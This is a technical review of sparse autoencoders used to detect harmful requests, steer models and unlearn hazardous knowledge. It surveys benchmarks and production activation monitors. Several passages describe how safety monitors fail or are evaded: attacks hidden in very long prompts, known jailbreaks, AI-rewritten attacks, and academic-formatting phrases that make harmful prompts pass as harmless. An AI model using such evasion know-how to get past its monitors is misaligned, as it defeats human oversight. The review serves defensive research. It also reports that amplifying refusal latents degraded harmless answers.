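Each score gives some evidence for one or two of the six guarantees, but usually under different conditions from the intended use.

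| Guarantee | Closest benchmark evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Interpretability, sparse probing | False alarms at the concept's real frequency |
| Recall | Sparse probing, absorption | Unusual wordings and cases that other latents have absorbed |
| Coverage | Recovery of artificial features | The real model's features, most of which nobody has listed |
| Causal effect | RAVEL, unlearning | The effect of the chosen latent on the behaviour of interest |
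| Faithfulness | Little direct evidence | Whether the unedited model uses the latents in an explanation |
| Stability | None within SAEBench | The same conclusion from a retrained SAE |

A latent that scores well on a benchmark can have very low precision in deployment if the concept is rarer there. Suppose half of a benchmark's texts contain a concept, and a latent correctly classifies 90% of the texts in each half. In deployment, the concept appears in one message in 1,000. At the same error rates, out of 100,000 messages, the latent would flag 90 of the 100 that contain the concept and 9,990 that do not, so its precision would be under 1%.

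A high score on RAVEL, which measures causal effect, also does not show that switching off one latent labelled "deception" would make a model more honest, because RAVEL's mask can combine many latents to change a fact the model gives about a city. A developer who wants to make that edit has to test its effect on honesty and compare it with simpler steering methods, as the AxBench benchmark does for other concepts.

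Benchmarks are more useful for ruling SAEs out than for showing that they work. If a new design does no better than a frozen baseline on a reliable test, its developers have little reason to claim that its latents match the model's features more closely. A particular latent may still be good enough for a given job. SAEBench covers only concepts that have labelled data, which are a small fraction of what a dictionary contains. A team studying a different concept needs its own labelled examples, drawn from the kind of text it will use the SAE on.

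## Detecting a concept that is known in advance

Safety teams often know what they want to detect, such as personal data in a customer's message or requests for help with a cyberattack. They can then collect examples and train a classifier on a model's activations. An SAE is worth adding if a classifier trained on its latents makes fewer mistakes than one trained directly on the activations, or if people learn something useful from seeing which latents the classifier uses.

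### From labelled examples to a classifier

A developer builds an SAE probe using the same procedure as the sparse probing benchmark. They label texts with and without the concept, record the model's activations on them at one layer, and train a linear classifier on the k SAE latents whose activations differ most between the two groups. The recorded activation often comes from the last token, which can carry information from all the tokens before it.

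The classifier gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a threshold:

score = a + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

An ordinary linear probe skips the SAE and gives a weight to every entry of the activation h.

Researchers usually compare probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

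Each token has its own activations, so the developer also has to choose how to combine them across a text, which is called pooling. The simplest option is to use only the last token's activations. Other options are averaging over all tokens or taking each latent's highest value in the text.

### What an SAE can add

An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so the latents can lose information but cannot add any. In the worked example with three latents, the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) both give z = (2, 0, 0). If the concept is present in the first case and absent in the second, a linear probe on the activations can tell them apart by their second entry, but no classifier that reads only the latents can.

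Latents can still make information easier to use. On the circle of days of the week, Monday and Thursday are not neighbours, so no straight line separates them from the other five days. If an SAE has one latent per day, a linear classifier can detect these two days by adding their latents.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition makes this problem general. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are present at once, a non-linear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has around 4,000. These figures are for recovering every concept, so a linear probe may still read a particular one well.

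Sparse probes were also supposed to generalise better. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can use anything that separates the training examples. If all the harmful examples are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly learn to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, to be less likely to pick up such accidental patterns.

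### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested these hopes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as determining whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The tests mainly used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs.

Their test simulates a practitioner who already has five methods for classifying raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and records its AUROC on separate test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the available methods and repeated the selection. Any rise in test AUROC is the benefit of SAEs to this practitioner. This design avoids the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

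With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score fell slightly, because the probe that scores best on validation data can still do worse on new data.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried four:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
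|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% of examples contain the concept | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts differ from training texts, for example in language (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation data are misleading under label noise and covariate shift, so there the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

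In one of the shifted tasks, an SAE probe failed because its latent for the phrase "living room" did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's label was right for the training data, but its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. Spurious latents were a smaller problem. When a language model ranked eight latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

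SAE probes beat the baselines more often when they pooled information across tokens, but much of that gain disappeared when a baseline did the same. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets, while those that used each latent's highest value across the text won on 19.6%. The baselines still read only the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe, which learns one direction for weighting each token and another for detecting the concept. The SAE probes' win rate then fell to 8.7%.

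The comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs because it used the layer where the baselines did best, and a concept might have a cleaner latent at another layer. However, newer SAE designs did not do significantly better, and the researchers replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

Later work suggests that the dictionary is one cause. In tests on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes to detect a feature and then tested them on combinations of features missing from the training data. A slower method that solves for the sparsest explanation of each activation was about 97% accurate when given the true feature directions. With an SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, SAE probes averaged 94.6% accuracy and raw-activation probes 95.6%. The slower method reached 95.8% with a dictionary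 it had learned itself. A better dictionary might therefore remove the deficit, but on these ordinary tasks it would gain very little over a linear probe on raw activations.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues studied one safety task in depth, training probes to recognise when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, whether or not the chatbot complies. They used about 4,000 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from different sources. The test set included harmless requests that looked harmful and kinds of jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data.

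The linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To test whether the SAE had lost relevant information, the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations.

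| SAE | AUROC lost, same sources | AUROC lost, shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For both SAEs, the loss was more than 15 times as large on the shifted set, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have thought the reconstruction error was harmless. Choosing too few latents cannot explain the loss, because these probes could use the whole reconstruction.

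Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the weakness of sparse probes:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE would give poor sparse probes.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from its dictionary.
- The SAE may have latents for accidental patterns as well as for the real signal, so sparsity would not favour the real signal.

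They suspect a mixture of explanations. The reconstruction results support the idea that something is missing, and the gains from fine-tuning suggest that better training can recover part of it. Neither result rules out the first explanation, under which better SAEs would not solve the problem.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and explore other approaches, such as comparing models before and after training. The probing results alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. On the AxBench benchmark, SAEs were also worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, clear successes should have been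 easier to find. But they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and did not claim that others should stop working on them.

### Studies in which SAEs did better

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic in 2024 on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either raw activations or each latent's highest value across the text. On other synthetic prompts, the classifiers using latents did as well as or slightly better than those using raw activations. The clearest gain was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, where AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. On prompts written by people, however, raw activations did slightly better.

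Kantamneni and colleagues question the Anthropic team's baseline for raw activations, which took the highest value of each entry across tokens. Taking the highest value makes sense for latents but not for entries that have no meaning of their own. If one token's activation is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which points in neither token's direction. An attention probe would have been a stronger baseline.

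The same issue affects the comparison by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, recorded whether each sum exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on these binary values for the whole dictionary. It detected toxic text in several languages with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the raw activation. But that probe used only the last token, so the gain may come from using the whole text. Training the SAE classifier on English and testing it on another language lowered its F1 by 15 to 20%.

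A third positive result is harder to attribute to a weak baseline. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it is reporting on its own product. For privacy reasons, it trained the detector only on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, but tested it on real ones. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed each message, and a classifier on its SAE latents labelled each token separately.

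The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including extensively tuned attention probes. The SAE probes were also less affected by wrong training labels. But they had no advantage on English text from the training distribution. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when answers had to mark an item's exact boundaries, and beat them when marking at least half of the item was enough. Rakuten nevertheless deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire argues that developers can add more probes to a model they already run at almost no cost, whereas each change to a fine-tuned detector requires more training.

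In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI also found that SAE-based probes beat raw-activation probes when little computation is available while the monitor runs. When more is available, they recommend prompting the model with a description of the monitoring task and then probing the resulting activations.

### Why the results differ

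| Study | Baseline probe | Tokens the SAE probe uses | Difference between training and test | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Five methods, plus attention probes | Last token, or all | None, or new languages and names | Raw activations |
| Smith and colleagues | Linear probe | One fixed token, or all | New sources and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Linear probe with each entry pooled separately | Last token, or all | Synthetic to translated or human-written | SAE on translated text, raw activations on human-written text |
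| Gallifant and colleagues | Linear probe on the last token | All | None, or new languages | SAE |
| Goodfire | Tuned attention probes, among others | Each token separately | Synthetic to real | SAE |

Unequal pooling could explain much of the advantage in the Anthropic and Gallifant studies. It matters less for harmful intent, because the relevant information in a chat model seems to collect at the token that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues found that reading that position worked about as well as reading the whole prompt.

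The Rakuten result needs another explanation. Goodfire suggests that the gap between synthetic and real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE was also relatively small, with eight latents per activation dimension instead of the more common 32, which might have reduced feature splitting. The task required a label for each token instead of one per prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The researchers changed several of these things at once, so nobody knows which one mattered.

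"Out of distribution" covers very different kinds of shift, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another. The "living room" latent failed when the language changed, but the Anthropic latents helped with translated prompts. A latent for a broad topic may work in several languages, unlike one for a specific phrase, which may work in only one.

### Monitors in 2026

Google now uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes compared in the paper take raw activations as input.

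A linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, at a threshold that kept false alarms on ordinary short prompts to about 1%. Averaging is probably one reason it missed the long-prompt attacks, since 100 suspicious tokens among 900,000 contribute 9,000 times less to the average than they would alone. The researchers selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted score over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest score. It missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks and 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, although its training data contained neither kind of attack.

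Detection performance depends heavily on the conditions of use, as the contrast with the 0.999 result for harmful intent shows. That earlier test used shorter prompts and measured ranking without fixing a threshold. Even the improved Gemini probe missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection. The overall error fell further when a language model judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain.

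Compute and memory use also matter when a monitor checks every token. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that continuous monitoring is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model. *GateWatch* (2026) adds that SAE encoders can take up a lot of GPU memory, which the system also needs for storing the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token and a full SAE encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 59 million. A detector that uses only 16 latents of a JumpReLU SAE needs about 57,000, because it can skip the rest of the encoder. With a TopK SAE, the detector needs the full encoder, because the SAE has to compare all the latents to find the largest.

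Some recent detectors use SAEs because suitable labels are unavailable. *NExT-Guard* (2026) selects latents that distinguish unsafe from safe text and uses them to stop a response while the model is still writing it, without token-level labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) builds its detector from safe examples alone and flags text that looks unusual by comparison. Switching one such method from raw activations to SAE latents raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. This gain is large, but an AUROC of 0.806 means that the method still rates a safe text as more likely to be unsafe than an unsafe one about a fifth of the time.

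### When an SAE detector is worth having

For a known concept with plenty of representative labels, a probe on raw activations is the better default. It needs less compute, is usually at least as accurate, and does not require training an SAE. If the evidence is spread over a long text, better pooling is likely to help more than an SAE.

An SAE detector is worth trying when there are no labelled examples, or when they differ from the texts the detector will be used on. Having few labels is a weaker reason, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs even with very small training sets. A simpler remedy for few labels is to add negative examples, which are usually easy to collect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Adding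 hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. When the labelled examples are synthetic and the detector will be used on real text, the evidence for SAEs is mixed, so a developer should build one detector with an SAE and one without, and compare them on a small set of real examples.

Many SAE flaws matter less for detecting a known concept than for other uses because developers can measure the detector's precision and recall directly. They do not need to know whether its latents match the model's own features. A retrained SAE would have different latents, but this does not matter as long as the detector keeps using the same SAE. Absorption and reconstruction error still matter, especially for kinds of text that the developers did not test.

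The other good reason to use an SAE is to inspect what a detector relies on. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to harmful prompts, almost all of them passed as harmless, and the classifier on raw activations made the same mistake. Phrases they found by inspecting the raw-activation classifier were much less effective at making harmful prompts pass as harmless.

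Inspecting latents by their labels is reliable only if the labels are accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who trusted the label would have rejected a good detector.

A team can also use an SAE to check its training data and a linear probe to detect the concept. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts before training any probes. The linear probe scored nearly perfectly and outperformed the SAE, but cleaning the data with the SAE may have contributed to that score.

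## Steering a model and removing knowledge

Steering means editing a model's activations while the model runs, for example to make it mention a topic, answer in German or refuse a dangerous request. A latent can detect a concept very well and still lack the causal effect required for steering.

### Steering step by step

The experimenter first picks a latent, usually by searching the labels for the target concept, and then chooses how strong the edit should be. The strength is often a multiple of the highest value the latent reaches on ordinary text. There are two common kinds of edit. Adding increases the latent's contribution by the same amount s on every token:

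h′ = h + s·dᵢ

Clamping sets the latent to a fixed value v, whatever its value was before:

h′ = h + (v − zᵢ)·dᵢ

Suppose the latent is at 2 on one token and at 0 on the next. Adding 5 gives 7 and 5, while clamping to 5 gives 5 and 5. Both formulas start from the original activation, so they keep the reconstruction error.

The model then writes text from the edited activations, and a person or another language model must check the result for side effects as well as the target concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used a latent for hair to steer a model as it continued the words "She saw a". A weak edit had no effect. An edit of well-chosen strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and a stronger edit produced the word "hair" over and over.

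### The AxBench comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering models and detecting concepts. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini then wrote example responses containing each concept. Methods that need training data received 144 examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept.

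To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and generated responses at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

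score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response rated 2 for the concept and 1 on the other two questions scores 1.2 overall. A response rated 0 on any question scores 0 overall, so a method cannot score well by filling incoherent text with the concept.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counted as half.

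| Method | How it works | Steering score | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction, or judges the text | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a small edit to activations | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all parameters (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
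| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE | The latent that has the concept as its label | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | The latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| LAT | Main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
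| PCA | First principal component of the examples | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | Direction that best separates the examples | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained to make the example responses likely | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |
| Bag of words | Classifier that only counts words | – | – | 0.914 |

Two further detection methods, both based on gradients, scored below 0.5.

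An average steering score of 0.165 is very low, about what a method would get if one response in twelve were perfect and the rest scored zero. SAEs trained on the 9B chat model did about equally badly, so the use of SAEs from the 2B model's base version instead of its chat version does not explain the result.

Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best detected each concept in the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But these latents were slightly worse for steering than those chosen by label. The linear probe likewise had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. This fits Garg and colleagues' distinction between the direction used to read a feature and the direction that represents it.

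With every steering method, stronger edits made the model worse at following instructions. In the later layers, they also made the concept appear more often, while in the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so the low scores partly reflect poor labelling. Several later papers tested how much better SAEs do when researchers choose latents more carefully.

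### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad and colleagues argue that many latents mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly make the model produce it. To estimate which tokens a latent promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token predictions, and take the top 20. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

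The output score measures the effect of a strong edit. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and compare its next-token predictions before and after amplifying the latent:

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the latent's list, p is that token's probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

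One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Latents in early layers typically had high input scores, and those in later layers typically had high output scores. Few latents had both.

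The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
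| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20. But at layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure appeared before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest this was because their random sample of instructions was different or because the judge is unstable. The other methods' scores come from the original AxBench run, so they might also have risen if those methods had been rerun.

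The filter also excludes concepts whose latents have low output scores from the SAE's average, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. The filtered result shows how well SAEs steer when a suitable latent exists, but there may not be one for the particular concept a developer wants.

### Interpretability and groups of latents

A clear label is only a weak sign that a latent will steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their interpretability scores with their AxBench steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared in those with several hundred active latents.

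Wang and colleagues also propose choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over choosing latents by the output score. However, they tried several groups of high-ranking latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the gain. Among the selected latents, interpretability no longer predicted steering.

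Because of feature splitting, one latent may also be too narrow to cover a whole concept. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with sets of latents that behaved differently on positive and negative examples. Some sets made up of the top 50 latents and 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150 worked better than the top 100. The paper's method adds latents whose decoder directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, to recover the parts of a split concept.

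Liu and colleagues tested two models on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and choosing between a document and the model's own knowledge. In five of the six combinations, the best set of latents beat a difference of means taken directly from the activations. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the success rate at reducing toxicity was 85.3% for the best set and 67.9% for the difference of means, with slightly less fluent text. Comparing the best set favours the SAE methods, because they included four selection rules, each tested with and without the added neighbours. Still, groups of latents can beat a simple steering vector when labelled examples are available to select them.

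### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired. They predicted that a post had a given tag if this share was above a threshold, and scored the match with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site.

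With tags from several of the eleven sites, these latents about matched the LoRA score reported in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, and its scores also rose with the new labels, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are easier for a model to understand. Most of the gap between SAEs and prompting disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the overall gap came mainly from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

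Two choices helped the SAEs. First, the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, using 400 responses per latent (20 strengths on each of 20 instructions). They present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing a strength for each concept, so the main difference is that the new search was more thorough. The second choice, selecting labels by keeping the 50 best pairs, matters more. It is a good way to find out whether any latents have the causal effects their labels predict, but it does not show how well an SAE would steer towards a concept chosen in advance.

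### Steering the language of an answer

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It gives Llama 3.1 8B a set of 70 questions translated into 32 languages. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and a rating of their relevance.

| Method | Target language | Relevance | Overall |
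|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means in activations | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Difference of means in SAE latents | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |

The SAE version of difference-of-means mostly failed to switch the language, though its answers stayed fairly relevant. Both versions use the same kind of data, so the gap between them looks like direct evidence against the SAE.

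However, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the SAE as the cause. SAEs were available for only five layers, and the selected settings used layer 20 for activations and layer 25 for latents. The paper also gives the SAE's strength as 5 in the list of settings but 15 in the text. Even if both methods used the same strength, their edits would not necessarily be equal, because one method sets the vector's length in activation space and the other sets it in latent space, before decoding.

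Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error may explain the gap. They kept each activation's error during the edit, but the error can still affect the steering direction. If bars denote averages over text in the target (T) and source (S) languages, then

D(z̄_T − z̄_S) = (h̄_T − h̄_S) − (ē_T − ē_S)

The direction computed from latents is thus the direction computed from activations minus the difference in average error. If the SAE reconstructs Japanese badly, some of what distinguishes Japanese ends up in the error and is missing from the steering direction. The scores for individual languages are consistent with this. The direction computed from latents scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, while the direction computed from activations scored above 84 for all three. Measuring the average error for each language would test this explanation.

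Other choices of latents may work much better. Gurgurov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cheng-Ting Chou and others in which editing a single latent switched the language in up to 90% of cases.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers may also want to remove an ability from a model, such as answering questions useful for making biological weapons. Removing an ability is called unlearning. The simplest way to do it with an SAE is to switch off the latents for the topic whenever they fire.

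Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried this in 2024 on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model can get these questions right by guessing, so they kept only those it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions for one model and 522 for the other. The results therefore cover only the part of the benchmark that each model knew reliably.

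Setting the latents to zero did little, so Farrell and colleagues had to set them to negative values. This can be necessary when a narrower latent has absorbed part of a concept. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of the concept's direction, 2 from the concept's own latent and 1 from the narrower one. Setting the concept's own latent to 0 leaves 1 unit, and setting it to −1 leaves none. On another text, the concept's own latent might supply all of the concept, and setting it to −1 would leave −1 units, a value the model may never produce by itself. Negative values can therefore remove more of a concept but also cause more side effects.

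Farrell and colleagues removed some biology knowledge by editing single latents, with little harm outside biology. When they edited many latents to cover several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

Later methods try to reduce this harm in two ways. Dynamic SAE Guardrails use the latents to decide whether an input concerns the forbidden topic, and edit the activations only if it does. Harmless inputs usually remain untouched, but if the detector misses a dangerous question, the model answers with its full knowledge. Other methods, including CRISP, use the SAE to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. The model then runs without the SAE, which matters for models that anyone can download, because users could leave out a runtime edit. A permanent change can still be undone by relearning, where someone restores the knowledge with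 a little further training. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that published results for these methods cannot be ranked, because the studies used different questions, attacks and tests of retained abilities.

SAEs have done better at removing concepts from image generators. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja introduced SAeUron, a method for diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps. SAeUron trains an SAE on activations from several of these steps and suppresses the latents most specific to an unwanted object or artistic style. It outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for removing objects and styles. This task may be easier because an object or a style is more distinct from its surroundings than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

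### The cost of more refusals

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and strengthen the model's tendency to refuse. Kyle O'Brien and others did this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by amplifying latents linked to refusal. The model resisted more jailbreaks, but it did worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal. The edit applied to every input, so the drop in performance would have affected all users.

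Newer systems edit more selectively. One of them, REINS, uses a gate to decide when to suppress latents for harmful content and amplify latents for refusal. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that an improvement in such a system may come from the gate instead of from better latents. Researchers could test this by using the same gate with a steering vector that does not come from an SAE.

### Labels, selection or the dictionary

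The gains from filtering latents and from human tags suggest that poor selection and poor labels explain much of the weak steering in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original automatic labels, their selected latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones, so selection helps even without better labels.

The remaining gap to prompting is not specific to SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, the best AxBench method that adds a single direction scored far below prompting. Adding one direction to every token may be a cruder way to control a model than giving it an instruction it was trained to follow.

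But selection can only find latents that the SAE contains. In a random sample of latents from all layers, Arad and colleagues found that about 60% had output scores below 0.01. Some of these latents may represent features that the model uses only to process its input, and those could not steer the model even in a perfect SAE. Others may be distorted. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the steering strength a latent needs depends partly on how crowded the decoder directions around it are, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. The relationship was weaker in late layers, and on one model crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

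For concepts that have a suitable latent, labels and selection therefore seem to be the main problem. For a concept chosen in advance, the dictionary itself may be the main problem, but nobody has measured how often it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would help. It would test several dictionaries alongside directions taken straight from the activations, with the same selection rules, gates and amount of tuning.

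### Experiments and safeguards

An imperfect edit can still provide good evidence about causes. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives simpler answers because a latent for "the user is a child" is active. The suspicion is supported if halving the latent consistently makes the answers more complex and equally large edits to unrelated latents do not. This holds even if the edit removes only part of the effect and the edited model would be a poor product. Auditors use steering this way to confirm findings. A failed edit is weaker evidence, because other latents or the reconstruction error may carry the same information.

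A deployed safeguard has to work on inputs its developers did not choose, including deliberate attacks. If an edit stops a dangerous answer 95% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. AxBench does not test this kind of reliability, because it uses ordinary instructions and averages the scores. The edit's side effects also reach every user whose input triggers it. A developer using SAE steering as a safeguard should therefore test it against determined attackers, measure how much it weakens other abilities, and compare it with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests. On current evidence, SAE steering is not reliable enough to be the only protection against a serious harm.

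## Finding concepts that nobody specified

Researchers often start without a concept in mind, unlike a developer who builds a detector or steers a model. They may want to know what makes people click on a headline, or how one chatbot's answers differ from another's. An SAE's dictionary gives them thousands of candidate concepts, including many they would not have thought to test.

### The argument for discovery

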